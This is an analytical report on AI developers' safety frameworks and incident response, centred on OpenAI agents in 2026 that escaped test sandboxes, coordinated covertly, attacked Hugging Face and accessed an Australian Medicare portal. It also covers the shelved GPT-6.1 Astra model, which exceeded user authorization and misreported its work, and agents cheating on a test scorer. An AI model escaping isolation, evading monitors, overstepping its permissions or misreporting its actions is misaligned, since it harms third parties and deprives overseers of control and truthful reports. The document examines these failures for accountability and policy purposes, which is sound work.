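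The framework offered better grounds for this pause than for the one in the summer. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical three weeks earlier, so the framework now required it to have sufficient safeguards while developing such models. An escape to the internet was a good reason to doubt that it had them. But it was the escape that prompted the halt, and the published accounts of the halt do not cite a clause of the framework.

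OpenAI was still writing the rules for such situations. On September 28, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper called full safety cases an aspiration and said a framework to codify these practices was in progress. The restart came three days later. In its explanation, as The Tribune reports it, OpenAI cited testing, repairs and better monitoring and shutdown systems, but no safety case.

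OpenAI did have one rule in place before the September escape. In August it had written that if its monitors flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of this most serious kind, staff took about two hours longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI apparently missed this commitment within weeks of announcing it, even though stopping one training run costs much less than stopping all of them.

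### A model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because no accident involving that model came first, though OpenAI said that a different model had escaped in September. In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorized without asking them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra had also done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

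OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. That was presumably an awkward time to withdraw a product. Jain said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI wanted this persistence, but a persistent agent may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

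OpenAI lost less than it might seem, since it gave up only an improvement and could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A model that misreports its work is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. After that summer, OpenAI also had reason to fear another public incident.

It is unclear whether the framework set the "bar" Jain spoke of. Its thresholds for cyberattacks concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. OpenAI considers unauthorized actions by a model when it judges whether the safeguards for a Critical system are sufficient, so the framework may have played a part. But Jain did not say where the bar was, and the news reports do not identify the two evaluations. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. An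 outsider can't tell whether the model missed a limit that existed before the tests or whether managers decided against it after seeing the results.

### Was the framework steering?

The evidence that OpenAI's plan was not guiding its decisions is strongest for the two general pauses. Both followed incidents, and OpenAI worked out many of the conditions for restarting while work was paused. Before July, its monitoring did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools. It extended the monitoring and tightened the isolation of its research systems only after agents' behavior had shown that the old arrangements were inadequate. A plan that was guiding those decisions would have specified beforehand which warning signs should stop a run and who could restart it.

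OpenAI's defenders can reply that the framework made restraint possible even where restraint was not required. By August OpenAI had a definition of Critical, tests to check models against it, and an advisory group to consider the results, so it could act within a day of concluding that Astra might meet the definition. Without that preparation, managers might have spent weeks arguing about whether the results were alarming. OpenAI makes a similar claim, and says the framework had already guided its preparations in June 2025, when its models approached the High level for biology.

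This defense depends on the people who do the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the same month as the attack. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI's decision resembles Alyeska's decision to give its dedicated spill team other duties years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. But Astra's assessment in August suggests that OpenAI could still evaluate a dangerous model, whatever had happened to the team.

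Outside pressure may explain some of the restraint better than either account. Lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI had to warn organizations about what its agents had done. A company in that position might well pause whatever its framework required. Such pressure could also have influenced the August 7 decision, which OpenAI announced only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Based on the public record, the framework probably mattered most in that decision and least in the summer pause.

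### What internal records could settle

Dated messages from the days around each pause would help most in establishing whether the framework guided the decision. If it did, someone should have cited its clauses when proposing to stop, and the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation before the leadership decided. If the pauses were improvised, the first messages would more likely discuss the incident, the press or legal exposure, and staff would probably have added references to the framework when they drafted the announcement.

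Records from before July might also show that OpenAI's staff had already seen agents leave their assigned tasks and had asked for tighter isolation. If managers agreed to fund it, the process was working but the attack came before it was finished. If they refused because it would slow down training, OpenAI would look more like Alyeska, whose president received a written warning five years before the spill.

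Investigators would want to know when OpenAI chose the pass mark for the two evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI chose it before the tests, that would be good evidence that a rule held back a commercial product. A pass mark chosen afterward would show that managers used their judgment, perhaps wisely, but outsiders would have less reason to expect the same decision next time. Internal estimates would show how much revenue the company believed it was giving up.

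The public learns mainly about the pauses that happened. A log of every request to stop a training run or delay a model, including those that managers turned down, would show how often they put the schedule ahead of safety.

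## What happened when developers faced real incidents?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed an attack by its own agents. Its staff did not trace the attack to them until nine days after it began. The company had a written incident plan at the time, so the weeks around the attack are a good case for applying the third test, whether an organization has the people, equipment and authority its plan requires, and the fourth, whether it has rehearsed.

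### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off, because they would hide what the model can do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the open internet. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, OpenAI describes several occasions when staff saw agents breaking these limits.

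In late May, during training runs, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

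On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, and on July 6 they told the company that makes the software. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, told law enforcement, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew at that point that the intruder was an AI agent, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

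OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents attacking the company's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

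In its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, OpenAI had described how it would handle such events:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI had said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw forbidden communication and internet access | Assess possible incidents that employees report, and notify the right teams |
| June 27 | On-call staff let the test continue after an alert | Contain incidents if necessary |
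| July 5–7 | Responders repaired the service and tests resumed | Find the root cause, scope and impact |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Run models in isolation with restricted network access, and monitor continuously |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked about its own data | Treat press reports as one way to detect an incident |
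| July 19 | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after an alert | Respond at any hour of the day |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | Consider whether to contact outsiders |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its report | Write a retrospective if needed |

OpenAI did best on the last two steps. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and it published far more than the framework required. It did worst on the early steps, when it could still have prevented the attack.

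The comparison is not entirely fair, because the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and only some internal uses of others. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. But the company wrote that its incident plan had "a broad scope", and the framework's four main risks included loss of control, such as a model evading its developer's controls.

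### A familiar response to an unfamiliar problem

The June 27 decision looks terrible in hindsight, but it may have seemed reasonable that day. Agents are supposed to attack things during a hacking test, so a security alert during one is weak evidence of an emergency. Stopping every run that triggered an alert would soon have annoyed the researchers.

The July decision is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had taken control of a real internal service outside the test. They fixed the weakness they found and removed the agents' credentials, as a competent security team would after an ordinary break-in. Then the tests resumed with agents that were still looking for a way out, and the agents found another within about a day.

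This is an affinity in Clarke's sense, because it treats a new problem as a familiar one. A team can repair a flaw in a piece of software, but the repair would not stop a large number of persistent agents from looking for the next flaw. OpenAI came close to this diagnosis when it wrote in its report that such behavior does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incidents.

Part of the failure was in communication rather than detection. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board on July 5, or did not see its significance. But the company's on-call responders had seen it eight days earlier, and one of its teams had seen it in May.

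### People, tools and authority

OpenAI had people on call, and they investigated the alerts. Before the attack, it had used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

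That estimate deserves some caution. OpenAI says it improved the monitors used in its investigation to catch the kinds of behavior it already knew had occurred. If the current monitors share those improvements, the estimate relies on knowledge OpenAI gained only after the behavior occurred. Another alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody had acted adequately on the alerts of June 27 and July 5.

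Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Shutting down the research model took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI then began building a tool to find and halt a given kind of test across the company, which suggests that it had no reliable way to do so in July.

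It is less clear who had the authority to stop a test. The on-call staff "advised" against stopping in June, and OpenAI does not say who would have decided if they had advised stopping. In August it promised to settle who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It also said it was adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident plan. So the incident plan OpenAI described to regulators in May apparently lacked specific instructions for one of the four risks in the same document.

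OpenAI had warned of this danger in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said that a model with High cyber abilities might get around the isolation and monitoring that constrained it, and that this could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is a large scale, but it is debatable whether a test counts as deployment. If it doesn't, the requirement did not cover the setting in which OpenAI deliberately ran dangerous models with fewer safeguards.

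On the third test, OpenAI was better equipped than Alyeska was in 1989, when Alyeska lacked most of the dispersant it needed. OpenAI had already built monitors and used them elsewhere, but had not extended them to these tests. Money and attention can close this gap between policy and practice. It is harder to say whether any isolation would hold against such agents for long.

### The drills OpenAI dropped

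OpenAI once planned to rehearse for fast-moving emergencies. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory". Staff would practice their default responses to foreseeable scenarios and look at how to withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI explained that it was shifting its attention to a "more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find their weaknesses.

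Red-teaming is useful for testing whether a safeguard holds, while a drill shows what people do after one has failed. In June and early July, OpenAI's tools did raise alerts, and the trouble began when people had to interpret them. A drill could have given the on-call staff practice at this beforehand. Organizers could have staged a suspicious alert during a hacking test and watched whether anyone stopped the run and whom they called.

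A drill that opened with an announcement that a model had escaped would have taught participants little, because the hard part on June 27 was recognizing that there was an emergency. The checkers at the Millstone nuclear plant had a similar problem because they had rehearsed only with operators who made no mistakes.

There is no public record that OpenAI held any of the drills it planned in 2023. No leading developer appears to have published the results of an exercise in shutting down a misbehaving model, containing a theft of model weights or notifying a government. Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", but a company can write procedures without practicing them. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has held the drills it promised.

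Developers may have run drills and kept the results private because publishing them would show attackers where a company is weak. But federal agencies publish evaluations of American nuclear plants' exercises, even though the plants also have secrets to protect. A developer could at least publish the date of a drill, the type of scenario and the number of problems found.

An organization can also learn from small incidents, as oil companies do from small spills. The July 4 outage could have served as a rehearsal, since it involved the same kind of agents and harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But the next escape came only three days after OpenAI discovered the problem, and the company spent those days on repairs.

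### Two slower notifications

OpenAI was slower to notify the Australian government. On June 18, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

The first part of the delay was a failure of detection, much like the one in July. The second part is harder to excuse, because OpenAI didn't need to finish investigating before telling a government that something may have happened. It contacted Hugging Face while still working out what had happened there, but Hugging Face had already gone public, so silence would have gained OpenAI little. The Australian case is the better test of how the company behaves when it may be the only one that knows about an incident.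 OpenAI had also promised on August 26, 15 days before it notified Australia, to define who coordinates notifications to affected parties.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Its models had broken into real systems during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest one at least three months after it happened. Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems before release, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

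The order of these disclosures suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack on Hugging Face prompted other companies to search their records or disclose incidents they already knew about. If they found incidents only by searching, their ordinary monitoring had missed them. Voluntary disclosure still gave outsiders information they probably wouldn't have had otherwise. A company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

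### When "lessons learned" are a fantasy

After an accident, an organization usually publishes a report on what it has learned. Birkland's *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) extends Clarke's concept from plans to these reports. Birkland argues that many have little to do with the real causes of a disaster, that officials produce them to prove they have "done something", and that people generally ignore them after publication. It is also hard to test whether anyone learned anything.

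In a later summary for The Society Pages, Birkland sorts the responses to disasters into five patterns:

1. Officials change policy abruptly and make little or no effort to learn from the event. His example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
2. They carry out an obviously incomplete investigation, and the report states the obvious or covers their tracks. He cites the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
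3. They investigate and also change policy, but the changes have little or no connection to the findings. The government launched the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the commission on the September 11 attacks.
4. They investigate thoroughly, but policy stays the same because of cost, delay or political opposition. Some aviation accidents end this way.
5. They investigate thoroughly and change policy because of what they found. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigators' report led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely.

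Birkland calls reports from the first three patterns "fantasy learning documents". He considers only the fifth pattern real learning, though an investigation that fits the fourth pattern can still be useful if someone acts on it later.

He also warns that the lessons often suit the investigators. Engineers, for example, tend to call for more spending on infrastructure. Readers of the 2026 reports can look for the same tendency, since an AI developer may be inclined to recommend more AI as the solution to a problem with AI.

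### Did the reports find the causes?

OpenAI's explanation of why its models behaved this way is detailed and often unflattering to the company. OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the model more likely to cheat on the test. It had also given its agents tasks that they might be unable to complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some took larger and larger risks to get a passing score.

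This analysis is informative, and OpenAI could act on it, for instance by removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken.

OpenAI says much less about what people did. It gives the date of the June 27 decision but doesn't say why the staff made it, what instructions they had or whether they consulted anyone more senior. It also doesn't say why the team that saw the problem in May failed to get the message to the leaders responsible, or whether the team tried. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges only a missed opportunity, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post on the same day it admitted a mistake by writing that they "should have".

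OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but it does not appear to have published the results. For now, outsiders know much more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why nobody stopped them.

### Did outsiders investigate?

Hugging Face published its own technical account in July, according to Fortune (2026). As the victim of the attack, Hugging Face had its own evidence and no obvious reason to protect the company responsible, so its account is a useful check on OpenAI's version. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.

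Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. There was too much to read, so the researchers used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable.

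The outsiders changed the explanation in at least one respect. Early accounts, including Fortune's, said the attack was a search for the test answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating and incorrectly predicted that the scorer would detect it. This matters in practice because hiding the answers better would not have removed this reason for the attack.

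METR acknowledges limits to its independence. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers stand by their findings, but write that some of their judgment calls were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

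The scope was a more serious limit. METR studied the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents during training. METR therefore had no mandate to examine why staff had missed the warnings, which is also the weakest part of OpenAI's report.

METR has since called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and it accepts that this could take weeks or months. An investigator with legal powers may find out sooner what the people involved did. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

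### Did anything change?

OpenAI paused training, isolated its research systems more tightly and began rewriting its framework. It also required monitoring of the agents' reasoning in training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes follow from the findings, so they do not fit Birkland's third pattern.

Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists several things it "is developing", including the rules for when a warning sign must go to someone more senior, which address the failures of May and June most directly. OpenAI also relies heavily on its own models to watch other models and search for weaknesses, as one would expect from Birkland's warning. The new safeguards therefore depend partly on the kind of system they are supposed to control. That may still be the right choice, since no human team could read 70,000 messages in five days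 while also deciding what to do about them.

Anthropic also reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping the tests was sensible because they had reached real organizations. In September, according to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. This could mean that its search was still finding old cases, which would be a good sign, or that the first review had been incomplete. Although a misconfigured test explains how a model reached a real company, it doesn't explain why the public heard nothing about it for months.

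Birkland's complaint that learning is hard to test applies less to OpenAI, because another of its models escaped on September 20. Responders stopped that run about two and a half hours after the alert. That was still slow, but in July they had needed about five and a half hours just to begin stopping the tests. The incidents differed in size, so the improvement may be partly luck. If OpenAI published its response time after every incident and drill, outsiders could see whether it was getting faster.

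## Do laws and outside reviewers make the frameworks more than symbolic?

Alaska's regulators approved Alyeska's oil-spill plan and federal regulators approved BP's, so official approval is weak evidence that a plan works. The sixth test is whether someone with no stake in a plan's approval can reject it. It also helps to know whether they ever have. AI developers used to write their frameworks without this check. Several governments have since passed laws that cover the frameworks, and some developers have agreed to let outsiders review their work.

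### How compliance can become symbolic

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, explained how legal oversight can become symbolic. Her main case was American employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers to decide how to comply. They created antidiscrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. Some of these protected employees and others existed mostly on paper, but personnel managers and lawyers came to see them as the normal signs of a law-abiding company. Judges gradually did the same, and took the existence of a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment. Employers had thus helped define what the law required of them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

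She and four colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' own structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, or when they had to rule on something about the organization that nobody could observe directly.

The safety of an AI model is hard to observe in the same way. A judge can see that a developer has thresholds, an advisory group and a system card, but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The finding about clout is more encouraging, because a state attorney general has far more of it than a dismissed employee. Edelman's work concerns employment law, which is very different from AI, so it suggests what to watch for but can't predict what judges will do.

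### Publishing, following and judging

A law can require a developer to publish a framework, require it to follow that framework, or let an official decide that the framework isn't good enough. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does the first two. Large developers must publish a framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A developer that breaks its own framework, publishes none, or makes a false statement that the law prohibits faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

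Nobody in California can reject a framework because its thresholds are too high or its safeguards too weak. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's legislators adopted the developers' own documents as the standard from the start, whereas judges in Edelman's cases took decades to do the same with employers' procedures. The legislators did specify which topics a framework must cover.

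Earlier versions of California's SB 53 were stronger. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists independent audits in the August 2025 draft, but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a summary of the law as enacted, mentions none. Another analysis for the California Legislature records that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and they made confidential any assessments of the risks from models used inside a company.

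Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The law he signed a year later also focuses on the largest developers. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked to write a bill the governor would sign.

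The European Union gives its regulators more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, though the public may see only a summary.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is more. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

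The Commission therefore has the power that the sixth test requires. But it is not known to have rejected a developer's framework, and the agency that approved BP's plan also had the power to reject it.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. Under Illinois's SB 315, audits begin in 2028. Their effect will depend on whether auditors may judge a framework too weak or may check only whether the company followed it. The federal government could obstruct these laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

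### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. KQED explains that developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents", but only if someone dies or is injured, or the harm is catastrophic. The law also excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Even if OpenAI had reported the attack, the public might not have learned of it, because the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law.

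The state's investigation uncovered incidents that a law written to make AI development more transparent had not brought to light. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, and his office says the company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

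In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but Edelman's work is a reason to examine its details, because a company that helps write a rule can steer the rule toward what the company already does.

### A disputed release

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said that a High rating for cyberattacks required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that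 OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

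The allegation remains unproven. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled what the framework meant. But OpenAI's defense has two weaknesses. It published its clarification together with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. OpenAI had treated inconclusive tests as a reason to add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, but it accepted such tests as sufficient reason not to add them to GPT-5.3-Codex.

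The dispute also shows how a legal duty to follow a framework can fail when the wording is ambiguous. A regulator can enforce "wait 14 days" fairly easily, but the company that wrote an ambiguous sentence interprets it first, and the public may never hear an independent interpretation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of developers: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

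### California goes to court

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It brought its two claims under older, broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisances instead of under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a judge accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for reassuring statements about safety even if they aren't in its framework.

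The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both sides could be right, since a company can give many briefings and still leave detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

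Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry.

The fines in the California case may be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though a judge might find many more violations. The orders California wants could cost OpenAI much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

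Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because a court can compel OpenAI to hand over documents. Congress brought Alyeska's internal warnings to light, and the court could similarly reveal documents showing why staff let the tests continue in June and July, which neither OpenAI nor METR has explained. A settlement before trial might keep those documents private.

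No court has yet ruled on the claims. In its reply to the suit, OpenAI pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehavior by its agents. If the judge treats the reports and the framework as evidence of reasonable care without asking whether they worked, the case will follow the pattern Edelman found in employment law.

Other states have tried to stop OpenAI's work more directly. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked the company to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so "in a controlled and responsible way". This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, but the letter isn't legally binding. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's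 *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### What reviewers can see, publish and stop

Developers can also invite outside review without waiting for a court to act. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one form of this, in which an independent firm checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. A developer could therefore pass a compliance review even if its framework were inadequate.

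They still expect compliance reviews to help. Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from their managers. Reviews could also supply some of the evidence about competitors that would trigger Anthropic's promise to match their safety or delay, although checking compliance alone would not show that a competitor's risk was low.

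Outside review has drawbacks, including the time it takes from staff and managers and the danger that a reviewer leaks secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

The value of an outside review depends on its terms. In the most modest version proposed, a large accounting firm would look at public documents and organization charts. The company would announce that a review had taken place, but would not delay anything, whatever the firm found. Such a review would associate a respected name with the framework but add very little knowledge. The table compares it with stronger forms of review.

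| Who reviews | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, modest version | Public documents and organization charts | The company says only that a review took place | Nothing |
| Accounting firm with technical experts, fullest version | Internal reports, staff interviews, models and computer systems | A summary, with details for selected readers | Certain steps, if the company agreed to wait until it complies |
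| METR and Redwood Research, after the Hugging Face attack | More than 1,000 transcripts, over six days | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | The work inside the company, on terms that are unclear | Unclear | No known power |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably the company's internal controls | Unclear | No legal power |
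| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Its decisions | Sales in the EU |
| A court in California | Whatever a judge orders the company to hand over | Evidence presented in open court | Whatever the judge prohibits |

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews, but neither appears to have published any results. Anthropic's yearly review will cover only procedure.

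Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026, when they pledged to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could notice things a visitor would miss, such as a warning that staff discuss for weeks but don't act on. It is unclear how far either company has carried out the pledge. Evaluators who depend on a company for daily access may also hesitate to criticize it. METR acknowledged this pressure after only six days at OpenAI.

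The White House accord of September 29 is formally the weakest arrangement. OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it, and it provides for outside auditors. But CBS News describes it as a statement of principles, under which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". An auditor who found those controls inadequate would have no legal power to make a company fix them.

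Of the reviewers in the table, only the Commission and the court can stop a developer against its will. Among the private arrangements, only METR's investigation has produced a substantial published result, and it changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. So far, then, the public has learned the most about a developer's models from reviewers with no power to stop the developer.

### Does a legal duty make promises vaguer?

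Supporters of laws like SB 53 can argue that such laws turn a voluntary promise into an obligation. Before 2026, a developer that violated its framework risked bad publicity. In California it now also risks a penalty, so its managers have a reason to ask lawyers whether a release complies with the framework. But the lawyers may also advise them to promise less. Because a company can be penalized for breaking a precise commitment but not for never making one, it will be tempted to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

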